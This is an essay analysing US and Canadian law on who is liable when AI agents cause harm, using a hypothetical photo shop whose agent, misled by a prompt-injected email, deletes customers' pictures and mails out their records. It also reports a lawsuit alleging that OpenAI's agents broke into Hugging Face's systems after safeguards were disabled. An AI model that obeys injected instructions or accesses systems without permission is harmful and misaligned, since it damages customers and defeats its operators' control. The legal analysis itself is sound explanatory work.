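*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the case people cite most often for the idea that a business answers for its AI. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, but linked to a page on the airline's site that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline later refused the reduction.

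The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, an online small-claims body, decided the Air Canada case on 14 February 2024. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called that "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website. Commentators often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it was the tribunal's paraphrase. Low (2024) quotes the passage in a mailing-list post as one of the two that mattered most.

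The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, this meant that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave false information through its chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post on the same mailing list as Low's, called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The ruling does not bind other courts, even in British Columbia. The facts also differ. Moffatt acted on the chatbot's answer, whereas the photo shop's customers relied on nothing the agent told them, and no outsider had interfered with Air Canada's chatbot. The tribunal blamed the airline for not taking reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and its reasoning did not depend on treating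 the chatbot as an employee. The photo shop could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, but an argument that its agent was a separate party would fail.

### Choosing, setting up and supervising the agent

Section 7.05 of the Restatement makes a principal liable for harm an agent causes if the principal was negligent in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" that agent. The rule applies even when an employee acted outside the scope of employment, so an employer can be liable when a clerk steals. It also extends to software fairly easily, because a business that is careless with a tool is already liable under ordinary negligence principles.

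For the photo shop, selecting means choosing an agent, perhaps without asking how well it resists injected content. Supervising means reading its logs, or holding bulk transfers until someone is awake to check them. A shop that kept its agent running unchanged after the vendor warned of attacks would be like an employer who keeps a clerk on after complaints. The customers' most promising ground is control over the agent's permissions, since a small shop cannot retrain a language model but can usually decide which folders its agent may open.

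Claims about negligent hiring or supervision often fail because the employer had no reason to think that the particular employee was dangerous. Knowledge of the danger is easier to prove with AI agents, because every agent built on a language model is vulnerable to injected content, and guidance from the NCSC and OWASP has made this public. Blame is harder to assign where the vendor sells an agent with wide permissions switched on and does not explain them. The photo shop could argue that it relied on a specialist, as a careful small business does, and courts may well accept that argument more readily from the shop than from a bank.

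### Does a business owe a duty to protect people's data?

The customers would also have to establish a duty of care, and American law does not generally require people to protect others from a stranger's crime. The leading decision in the other direction is the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Employees of UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, sued after criminals stole personal and financial information about some 62,000 current and former staff. According to Midpage's case summary, *Dittman, B., Aplt. v. UPMC*, the thieves used the data to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC required them to provide the data, then kept it on an internet-accessible system without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication.

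UPMC objected that it had no duty to protect its staff from crimes by third parties, and that negligence law did not cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss not caused by injury to a person or damage to property. Two lower courts ruled for UPMC, but in November 2018 the state's highest court rejected both objections. It reasoned that UPMC had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it insecurely. Fenwick's *Pennsylvania High Court’s Dittman Ruling Makes It Harder To Dismiss Data Breach* quotes the court's finding that the theft was "within the scope of the risk created by" UPMC, so the thieves' crime did not remove the duty. The court allowed the claim for economic loss because the duty came from the general law rather than a contract.

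The customers' lawyers could easily adapt this reasoning. The shop collected the records and gave access to an agent that reads strangers' mail. The shop's own agent then sent the records out, whereas UPMC's thieves had to break in. The shop would answer that its customers could have gone elsewhere, while UPMC's staff had no choice about handing over their data, and that a list of people who order prints is less sensitive than tax and bank details. *Dittman* concerned stolen data, so it does not settle what the shop owes for the pictures its agent deleted.

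Ropes & Gray (2019), a law firm's note on the ruling, describes it as the first by a state supreme court to formally recognise such a duty. Hunton Privacy Blog (2018), however, notes that the judges saw themselves as applying an existing duty to new facts, and that at that early stage they had to accept the employees' allegations as true. So the ruling let the claim proceed without finding that UPMC had been careless.

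Not every state has followed. In *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), an employee of Georgia's labour department accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with the personal details of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients. Georgia's Supreme Court held that the department owed those people no general duty to protect their information. The photo shop's customers would therefore have a much better claim in Pennsylvania than in Georgia. The same question of duty comes up in the suits against businesses that used the file-transfer program MOVEit. A European shop would also have duties under data protection law, whatever the courts decided about negligence.

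### California's AB 316

In California, defendants cannot answer either kind of claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, has barred that defence since 1 January 2026 for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. In the photo shop's case, that covers the model developer, the vendor that adapted the model, and the shop.

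The statute does not make anyone liable, so a claimant still has to prove a duty, carelessness and a loss, or the elements of some other claim. Defendants keep their other defences. Independent Tribune mentions two: that the company's conduct did not lead to the injury, and that others share the responsibility. The statute also still allows evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable.

In cases of injected content, this leaves defendants with their best argument. The photo shop could blame the person who wrote the email and would not need to claim that its agent acted alone. AB 316 is more useful in cases like PocketOS, where there was no attacker and a defendant might try to blame the model. It would still stop the shop from calling its agent's response to the email an independent decision by the AI, but the shop could make nearly the same point by saying that nobody could have foreseen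 the response.

Blaming the attacker may not reduce what the shop owes by much. Under California law, defendants who are jointly responsible for a harm are each liable for all of the claimant's economic losses, and only damages for things like distress are divided by share of fault. If a jury put 80% of the blame on the attacker and 20% on the shop, the shop could still owe the full €40,000 that customers lost to fraud. It would have the right to recover the attacker's share, but nobody can find the attacker.

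### The suit over OpenAI's agents

The first case likely to test AB 316 on AI agents concerns the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. As far as anyone knows, the break-in involved no injected content. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the lawsuit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

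LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, taking or using data from them, and introducing a "computer contaminant". LASST cites AB 316 to preempt the defense that the agents, not the company, did the hacking, and argues that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer of the AI.

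The statute requires knowledge, which is hard to prove when software does the hacking. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges employees or officers acted with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST relies on OpenAI's decisions to disable cyber safeguards and to set the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. A photo shop whose agent was tricked overnight has done nothing comparable. A win for OpenAI on this point would have little bearing on negligence claims, which do not require proof of knowledge.

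LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. It seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants sue only if they have lost money or property themselves. It says it qualifies because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so the argument has legal support, though OpenAI can dispute whether the facts fit it.

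OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. A decision for LASST could establish that a company answers for its agents under at least one statute, but the court will not have to decide who pays for a loss, since no damages are in dispute. It also will not have to separate the deployer's responsibility from the developer's, because OpenAI was both.

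### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic, whose models run many companies' agents, describes the same uncertainty in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that the company expects that customers and users may bring claims over what rogue agents do. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that, according to the prospectus, it is unsettled whether and when an agent's action legally binds the person or organisation that deployed it. It mentions deleted data and financial transactions as harms that may be hard to reverse, and security flaws as one possible cause.

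*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reported in October that the public version of the filing lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure to warn as possible grounds for claims. These claims could arise from a model's output, from autonomous agents or from the way customers use the technology. Companies going public list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, and this filing's risk section runs to about 94 pages. The filing is therefore not an admission that Anthropic would be liable, but it does make it awkward for the company to argue later that the law clearly places such losses on its customers.

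Regulators have not settled this either. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool does something unforeseen. The photo shop would call itself an innocent user, though its customers would dispute that the result was unforeseen.

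## Can victims sue the software's maker in negligence for an attacker's crime?

The photo shop's customers may prefer to sue the agent vendor, which probably has more money than the shop and decided how the agent works. They have no contract with the vendor, but that alone has not protected American manufacturers since *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co* (1916). In that case, a wheel on a new car collapsed and injured the driver, who had bought the car from a dealer. New York's highest court held that Buick still owed the driver a duty of care, because a car with a bad wheel is plainly dangerous to whoever uses it. Unlike the driver, the photo shop's customers were harmed by a criminal's act, and they lost money and pictures rather than suffering physical injuries.

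The closest American litigation concerns MOVEit, a file-transfer program whose maker is facing negligence claims from people it never dealt with.

### The MOVEit break-in

Progress Software, a Massachusetts company, makes MOVEit Transfer and sells it to organisations that exchange large or confidential files. Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms leading the victims' case, describes it as "on-premises" software for "secure collaboration". Customers install on-premises software on their own servers, so Progress never held the files.

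In May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p began breaking into those servers. The flaws it exploited included one that allowed SQL injection, the older database attack that the NCSC post contrasts with prompt injection. Cl0p took data from more than 2,600 organisations, including records on tens of millions of people. Progress released a fix within days, but it came too late for most of those organisations.

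Unlike the photo shop's customers, who chose the shop, some of these people had never even dealt with the business that ran MOVEit. For instance, a pension fund might send its members' details to a contractor that checks whether any of them have died, and the contractor might use MOVEit.

The lawsuits went to a single federal judge, Allison Burroughs, in Massachusetts. On 31 July 2025 she ruled on requests to dismiss two test cases, with Order 22 dealing with Progress and Order 23 with businesses that used the software. At this stage a judge assumes that the claimants' allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Cohen Milstein reports that she largely denied the requests. The victims may therefore seek evidence that Progress was careless, which they still have to prove.

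### Guarding against someone else's crime

Progress argued that it had no duty to prevent another party's crime. That is the general rule, so a passer-by who sees a burglar climb through a window has no legal duty to intervene. To decide whether Progress had a duty, Burroughs relied on three sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older American Law Institute summary that courts still use heavily in negligence cases.

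Under section 302B, an act can be negligent because it creates an unreasonable risk that someone else will do harm, even by committing a crime. A comment to the section describes two typical situations: the defendant has a special responsibility to protect the victim, or the defendant's own act has exposed the victim to a high risk that a reasonable person would have taken into account. The claim against Progress fits the second, because the victims complain that it sold a program with a security flaw to organisations that would use it for other people's records.

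Under section 448, a crime normally breaks the causal link between an earlier careless act and the harm, even if the carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity. The link survives if the careless party should have realised that it was creating such an opportunity and that somebody might take it. Cl0p's record helps the victims because, as Cohen Milstein notes, the group had already attacked similar products. It had stolen data through Accellion's file-transfer software in the winter of 2020–21 and through GoAnywhere only months before it attacked MOVEit.

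Section 299A requires anyone who provides services in a trade to use the skill and knowledge that its members in good standing normally have. Programmers have known for more than twenty years how to prevent SQL injection. In March 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI urged software makers to eliminate it, and noted that others had been calling it "unforgivable" since at least 2007. The victims can therefore present the alleged fault as a lapse in ordinary competence, which a jury would find easier to follow than an argument about how much foresight Progress should have had.

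Progress also argued that it had no special relationship with the victims, meaning one in which one side depends on the other for protection, as a guest does on an innkeeper or a pupil on a school. This is a good defence for someone who only stood by, but a weaker one for someone accused of creating the danger, and it did not stop the negligence claims here.

Massachusetts courts had accepted that distinction well before it arose in cases about computers. In *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), a homeowner had let a partner's son, who had a history of violence, come and go freely in a house with a gun collection. The son took one of the guns and fatally shot a police officer. The state's highest court held that the homeowner owed the officer a duty of care over how the guns were stored, although the two had no relationship.

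A vendor would cite *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court refused to hold handgun makers responsible for negligent marketing that had allegedly helped guns reach criminals. The court worried about the huge number of potential claimants and thought the connection too remote, because it ran from the maker through distributors, dealers and buyers to whoever fired the gun. An agent vendor's connection to the victims is more direct, since its own product sends the records out. Beretta's guns also worked as designed, whereas no vendor designs an agent to obey strangers. Still, a New York judge might be persuaded by a vendor's argument that language models work by following text and that a criminal turned this useful ability against the agent's owner.

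### Injuries that a court will recognise

Progress also disputed whether the victims had suffered harm that negligence law compensates. People whose data has leaked usually claim for fraud, time spent dealing with it, credit monitoring and worry. Courts are much more willing to compensate actual fraud than worry. The negligence claims mostly went ahead, so at least some of the alleged harms were enough at this stage.

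Federal courts can hear a case only if the claimant has suffered a real injury, or faces one soon, and can trace it to the defendant's conduct. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts considered claims by two former patients whose details hackers had stolen from a pharmacy. Somebody had filed a false tax return in one patient's name, which the court counted as a real injury. The other had suffered no fraud, but the court let that claim proceed too, because criminals had deliberately taken the data and already misused some of it, and because the patient had spent time guarding against the risk.

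A suit can also fail because it was filed too early. Cl0p attacked in May 2023 but did not publish the data until 15 August. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026) reports that on 6 February 2026 Burroughs dismissed suits against Franklin Mint Federal Credit Union and Athene Annuity and Life Company because the claimants had sued before the data was published and so could not plausibly connect any harm to the breach.

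The photo shop's customers could run into the same trouble. An attacker who receives 2,000 records by email may use them without ever publishing them, and a customer who finds a strange charge on a bank statement would have to show that the details came from the shop rather than from one of the many other recent leaks. The agent's log of sent mail would help the customers by showing exactly which records left and when. Deletion is simpler to prove, since the customer can identify a picture that is now missing.

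The Indiana claims failed. The usual obstacle in that state is *Pisciotta v. Old National Bancorp* (2007), a federal appeals case about people whose details an intruder had taken from a bank's website. They had not yet lost any money but wanted the bank to pay for credit monitoring. The court noted that Indiana's legislature had required companies to notify people of data breaches without giving those people a right to sue, and concluded that Indiana's courts would not create one. Negligence is state law, so a federal judge has to predict what each state's highest court would do. An injection that leaked data on people in every state could therefore leave some with a claim against the vendor and others with none.

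### The businesses that had the data

Order 23 concerns companies in the photo shop's position, which collected people's data or handled it for others and relied on Progress's software to move it. According to Cohen Milstein, which summarises the July rulings together, claims in negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment could go forward, as could many state consumer protection claims. A contract claim fits these companies better than Progress, because some of the victims were their customers.

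Burroughs reconsidered the July rulings in January 2026 in Order 28. That order also addressed the pleadings and made no finding of fault.

Several businesses have since agreed to pay to end their part of the litigation. In January 2026 the judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement covering people whom Cadence Bank had notified. According to Law360's *IN RE* page on the case, a family-owned Nebraska bank agreed in March to pay $2.4 million. An April entry reports that Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, or about $12.50 each before lawyers' fees.

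None of these payments proves that anyone was careless. In March, claimants in one of the cases filed the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026), seeking approval of a settlement that the defendant did not contest. A judge considering such a request decides whether the terms are fair to the people they cover, and nobody has to show what went wrong with the software. All these settlements also involve businesses affected by the flaw, not the company that wrote the code. That may be more because those defendants wanted to end the case than because they deserved to pay.

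At $12.50 a head, the photo shop's 2,000 customers would get a total of $25,000, too little to interest most law firms. The MOVEit litigation is going ahead because one flaw exposed thousands of organisations. Customers of a single shop would have a realistic chance against the vendor only if the same hidden instruction had worked on many of the vendor's other clients, or if a regulator or an insurer took up the matter.

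### When the loss is only money

Progress also raised the pure economic loss rule, a defence that Burroughs left for later and that may be the most dangerous one for the victims. Under this rule, a person who has suffered neither injury nor property damage generally cannot recover financial losses in negligence.

In the classic American case, *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock's workers damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship could not use the ship for two weeks. The Supreme Court did not let that company recover its losses from the dry dock, because the propeller belonged to someone else.

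Judges give two main reasons for the rule. The first is that financial losses spread without limit. Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the *MacPherson* opinion, later warned in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The second is that people can deal with financial risk in a contract, and courts should not rewrite the bargain afterwards.

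States differ because they give these reasons different weight. New Jersey's Supreme Court relaxed the rule in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), after a chemical leak in a rail yard forced an airport terminal to evacuate and an airline lost a day's business. The court held that a careless company must pay for financial loss to a particular, identifiable group that it could have foreseen harming. Massachusetts has kept closer to the traditional rule. In *Cumis Insurance Society v. BJ's Wholesale Club* (2009), thieves stole card data that a retailer should not have stored, and credit unions paid for the resulting fraud and new cards. The state's highest court held that the rule barred the credit unions' negligence claim.

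Courts elsewhere have split in much the same way over data breaches. After hackers stole card numbers from the payment processor Heartland, the banks that had issued the cards sued it in negligence, though they had no contract with it. In *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems* (2013), a federal appeals court applying New Jersey law let the claim proceed because Heartland knew which banks would suffer and they might have had no other remedy. Five years later, in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets*, another federal appeals court refused a similar claim under Illinois and Missouri law, largely because the card networks' contracts already provided for some of these losses. Pennsylvania's *Dittman* ruling, on UPMC's staff, is among the decisions more favorable to plaintiffs.

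Neither reason for the rule fits the photo shop's customers very well. The leaked file lists the members of the class, so the class is not indeterminate. The customers also had no chance to bargain with the vendor, whereas a bank knowingly accepts a card network's terms when it joins. The defendants have a better argument in the size of the total liability. In a breach like MOVEit's, payments of $12.50 to 50 million people would come to $625 million, and a judge may hesitate to impose that liability on one software company for one mistake.

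### Leaked data and deleted data

The rule may treat the photo shop's leaked records differently from its deleted ones. A leaked record is still on the shop's disk, undamaged, and the harm comes from what somebody does with the copy. In *In re TJX* (2009), a case about card data stolen from the owner of the T.J. Maxx stores, the banks argued that the data was their property and that the theft had made it worthless. The federal appeals court for Massachusetts accepted that data can have value and lose it, but it treated the loss as purely economic because nothing had been physically destroyed. It would treat the €40,000 that customers lost to fraud the same way.

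Deleting data looks much more like property damage than leaking it does. Courts have disagreed about this too, mostly in disputes over insurance for "physical" loss. In *National Ink and Stitch v. State Auto* (2020), a federal judge in Maryland held that an embroidery and screen-printing business had suffered a physical loss when ransomware locked it out of its files. Ohio's Supreme Court decided the opposite for a software company in *EMOI Services v. Owners Insurance* (2022), reasoning that software has no physical existence to damage. These judges were interpreting insurance policies, so their rulings are only a guide to what a court would do in a negligence case.

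New York's highest court came nearer to the question in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007). An insurer had taken back a computer from one of its insurance agents, along with the agent's own electronic records. The court allowed a claim for conversion, the civil wrong of taking or destroying another's property, and saw no reason to treat electronic records differently from paper ones. Conversion requires an intentional act, so a victim could not use it against a vendor that was only careless. But a court that treats stored files as property in conversion would need a reason not to do so in negligence.

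The customers would then have to show that the deleted files were their property. They may have owned the copyright in the pictures while the shop owned or rented the storage that held the copies. A vendor could argue that the customers are like the company that hired the ship in *Robins Dry Dock*, which suffered a loss because someone else's property was damaged. A customer who had handed over the only copy would have a stronger case than the vendor on this point. A customer who still had the originals on a phone would have lost very little.

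Suppose the customers prove that the vendor owed them a duty and was careless. If the court applies a strict rule and doesn't count data as property, they recover nothing. If it counts the deleted pictures as property, they recover the €30,000 spent on restoring them. Under an approach like Pennsylvania's, they could recover both that and the €40,000 lost to fraud.

A victim whose property was damaged can also claim financial losses that result from the damage. If the agent deleted a client's pictures that a wedding photographer had stored with the shop, the photographer might claim the lost fee as well as the cost of recovering the pictures, provided the vendor could have foreseen such a loss. Someone who lost just as much to fraud because the agent leaked their address in the same incident might get nothing.

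### From a file-transfer program to an agent

The *MOVEit* ruling helps the photo shop's customers argue that a software maker can owe a duty to strangers, but it helps less on what that duty requires. SQL injection has a known and complete remedy, so the claimants against Progress need only show that it did not apply that remedy everywhere it should have. Prompt injection has no such remedy, so a vendor that uses every defence its competitors use has arguably shown all the skill that section 299A demands, even if an attack gets through.

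The customers would therefore have to argue that the vendor was careless in what it let the agent do once an attacker had fooled it. A vendor's engineers know how to keep deleted files recoverable or make an agent ask before it exports a customer list, just as Progress's engineers knew how to keep commands out of a database query. Argued this way, the case against the vendor is much like the one against Progress, although the customers would still have to show that the precaution's benefit outweighed its burden.

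Vendors may also argue that, because no fix exists, the law should not impose a duty that nobody can fulfil. This seems to misunderstand the duty, which is to take reasonable care, not to succeed. But section 302B blurs the line between duty and carelessness. Under a further comment, courts should weigh the size of the risk against the burden of precautions, and consider whether someone else can be expected to prevent the harm. A vendor would stress that last factor, because the shop chose which folders to connect, could read the logs, and knew which customers' pictures were irreplaceable. The vendor's position is worse if it delivered the agent with every permission switched on, because it should then have expected a small shop to leave them that way.

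The case for foreseeability is at least as strong against an agent vendor as against Progress. As far as the public record shows, Progress did not know about the hole Cl0p used until the attack was under way, so the victims have to rely on Cl0p's earlier targets and on what any programmer knows about databases. An agent vendor knows the exact weakness before it sells anything, because model suppliers publish the share of attacks that succeed and the vendor can run the same tests on its own product. That vendor would find it close to impossible to argue, under section 448, that it could not have been expected to realise a stranger might exploit the weakness.

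A claim that survives a motion to dismiss gives the claimants access to the defendant's internal documents. In *MOVEit*, those would include records of how Progress reviewed its code. In a case about an AI agent, they would include the vendor's test results and any messages in which someone asked for a confirmation step and someone else refused it because customers found it annoying.

The agent vendor may also be closer to the data. Progress's MOVEit ran on customers' servers, but many agents run on the vendor's, so the vendor holds, or at least handles, the photo shop's mail and files. That would make it less like Progress and more like Blackbaud, which stores donor records for charities and schools. After hackers broke into Blackbaud's systems, a federal judge in South Carolina held in 2021 that the company could owe a duty to the donors, who had no contract with it. A vendor that hosts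 the agent would lose Progress's most natural argument, that it never held the victims' data.

### One step further back

The model developer is more remote from the harm than Progress was. Progress supplied a finished program to the organisations that lost the data. The developer supplies a part, the vendor builds a product around it, and the shop decides where to use it. The model can write a command to delete a folder, but it can't delete anything until somebody connects it to tools. The developer would argue that the vendor committed the dangerous act, in the sense of section 302B.

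Cardozo saw a similar problem in *MacPherson*. Buick had bought the faulty wheel from another company, and Cardozo declined to decide whether the injured driver could have sued the wheel's maker. He reasoned that a faulty part usually hurts someone only if the assembler also fails to inspect it, so the part maker's fault might be too remote. New York's courts later extended the duty to makers of parts, but a part maker can usually defend itself by showing that its part was sound and that the assembler misused it.

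A developer of language models would have difficulty making that argument about injection. The failure to separate instructions from other text is a property of the model, and the vendor cannot remove it by inspection. Developers also train their models to use tools and sell them for that purpose, so they can hardly claim that a vendor's use of those tools was unexpected. Their better defence is that they warned the vendor about the weakness, with figures, and that a specialist company that knows about a danger should be the one to guard against it. A court would probably give great weight to how clear the warning was. The defence would be much weaker if the developer had described its model as safe for unattended work with outside mail.

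The steps disappear when one company is both developer and vendor. Anthropic sells Claude Code on its own models, so a person harmed through it would have a single company to sue. A developer can also be far from the victim in the chain of contracts but close to the data. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, every email that the photo shop's agent reads passes through them, including the one with the hidden instruction, and the developer may be able to screen for it. Progress had no comparable view of what Cl0p was doing on its customers' servers.

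By contrast, a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download does not see the mail, may not know who is running the model, and cannot force anyone to install an improved version. Progress at least had a list of customers it could send the repair to.

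## Is an agent open to injection a defective product under US law?

To win a negligence claim, the photo shop's customers have to prove that someone was careless. Strict product liability would let them prove instead that the agent was defective, and the vendor could not escape liability by showing that it had been careful. American courts developed it for cars, machines and bottled drinks, so the customers would first have to persuade a judge that an agent is a product.

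### Is software a product?

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, makes the seller of a defective product liable for physical harm to its users or their property. The comments give examples of products, including a tyre, a chair and a grinding wheel, but don't define the term. Courts soon extended the rule to bystanders. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court allowed claims by the occupants of a car hit by an allegedly defective one. That helps the photo shop's customers, who never bought or used the agent.

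The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Things like electricity also count if people distribute and use them much as they do goods, but services do not. Software isn't tangible, so a claimant has to argue by analogy. The photo shop's agent is a harder case than a program sold in a box, because the shop pays a yearly fee for something that may run entirely on the vendor's computers, which the vendor would call a service.

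Older decisions can be cited for and against treating software as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But the court accepted that an aeronautical chart could be a product, since a pilot uses it much like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one too. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that a tool for scoring the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was not tangible.

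### Character AI, Instagram and YouTube

The leading ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot on the Character AI app. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims. According to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026), Conway ruled that the app could be a product under product liability law, and that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. Conway limited the product claims to faults in the app, excluding the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

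That distinction suits a claim about injected content, because deleting a folder does not express an idea. The ruling on Google is also relevant to the model developer, which supplies a part for the vendor's agent. But Conway decided only whether the claims could proceed, and in July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parties to *Montoya*, a related suit in Colorado, also settled, so neither a jury nor an appeals court reviewed the theory.

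Judges have disagreed about how product liability law applies to social media platforms. Thousands of young people, parents and schools are suing Meta, YouTube and others over designs that allegedly cause addiction. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the federal suits, declined in 2023 to decide whether a platform as a whole is a product. She instead asked whether each feature, such as parental controls, resembled a tangible product or was closer to speech. The month before, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handles the parallel suits in California's state courts, had dismissed the strict product liability claims but let the negligence claims continue.

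The first of Kuhl's cases to reach a jury ended on 25 March 2026 with a verdict for a 20-year-old known as K.G.M. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for more than 40 hours and awarded $3 million in compensation. Meta was to pay 70% and YouTube 30%. Good Morning America reports that ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question. The jury then added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Google said it would appeal.

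The K.G.M. jury found Meta negligent, though people often describe the verdict as one of product liability. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) shows that jurors answered yes when asked whether Meta was "negligent in the design or operation of Instagram" and whether a reasonable platform designer would have warned users of the danger. They were not asked whether Instagram was a product or was defective. For the photo shop's customers, K.G.M. is evidence that a jury will blame a software company for careless design, but it does not change Kuhl's earlier ruling on strict liability.

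### What would the defect be?

If the agent is a product, the customers must identify a defect. The simplest kind is a manufacturing defect, in which one item departs from its design, such as a cracked bottle. Liability for this kind is strict, so the maker pays even if its inspections were excellent. But every copy of the agent has the same weakness, so the vendor would argue that this copy matches its design.

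The customers could answer that nobody designed the agent to obey strangers. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes sorting agent cases by how closely the agent followed a plan its user had authorised. Yao would apply strict product liability where the agent changes its goals or uses tools without checking with the user, and would use the log of the agent's steps to find where it left the plan. In the photo shop's log, that would be at the hostile email. But Yao's category concerns agents that leave the plan on their own, whereas an outsider caused this agent to do so.

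Courts would probably treat an agent's openness to injection as a design defect, meaning the product is made as planned but the plan itself is unsafe. They use two tests for design defects.

The older test, from the comments to section 402A, asks whether the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The customers would do well under this test, because hardly anyone expects an email from a stranger to make a shop's software delete their pictures, especially if the vendor advertised the agent as safe to leave running overnight. But since *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California has reserved the test for failures that people can judge from everyday experience. A judge who thought that injection required expert evidence would not let the jury apply the test. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), by contrast, Florida's Supreme Court chose the consumer expectations test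 over the Third Restatement's approach.

Under the Third Restatement, published in 1998, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Judges weigh the danger against the cost and usefulness of the safer design, much as Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution in negligence cases. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, corrects the newsletter's earlier essay, which had treated strict liability as applying equally to manufacturing and design defects even though the Restatement had made the design test "more like negligence".

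Strict liability may therefore help the customers less than they hope. They no longer have to prove what the vendor's engineers knew or discussed, but they still have to produce a better design. California makes that easier. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This shift could matter a great deal because the vendor has the test results.

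### Is a safer agent still a reasonable design if it does less?

An agent that cannot act on strangers' text would be nearly useless for answering a shop's mail. Buyers need a design that blocks the damage but can still do most of the work. CaMeL, the design from Google and ETH Zurich, completed somewhat fewer test tasks than an undefended system. A claimant could present CaMeL as proof that a safer design existed, and a vendor could argue that customers would not buy it because it completes fewer tasks.

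Courts have accepted that a safer design can reduce a product's usefulness too much to be required. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a passenger hurt in a Volkswagen van argued that the front should have absorbed more of the crash, as an ordinary car's would. A federal appeals court refused to hold the van to that standard because its short front gave it so much room inside. *Linegar v. Armour of America* (1990) is closer to injection because a criminal did the harm. A gunman killed a Missouri state trooper with a shot that passed between the panels of a bullet-resistant vest. Another appeals court overturned a $1.5 million verdict against the vest's maker because a vest with open sides was cooler and easier to move in, the highway patrol had chosen that style, and anyone could see what it left uncovered.

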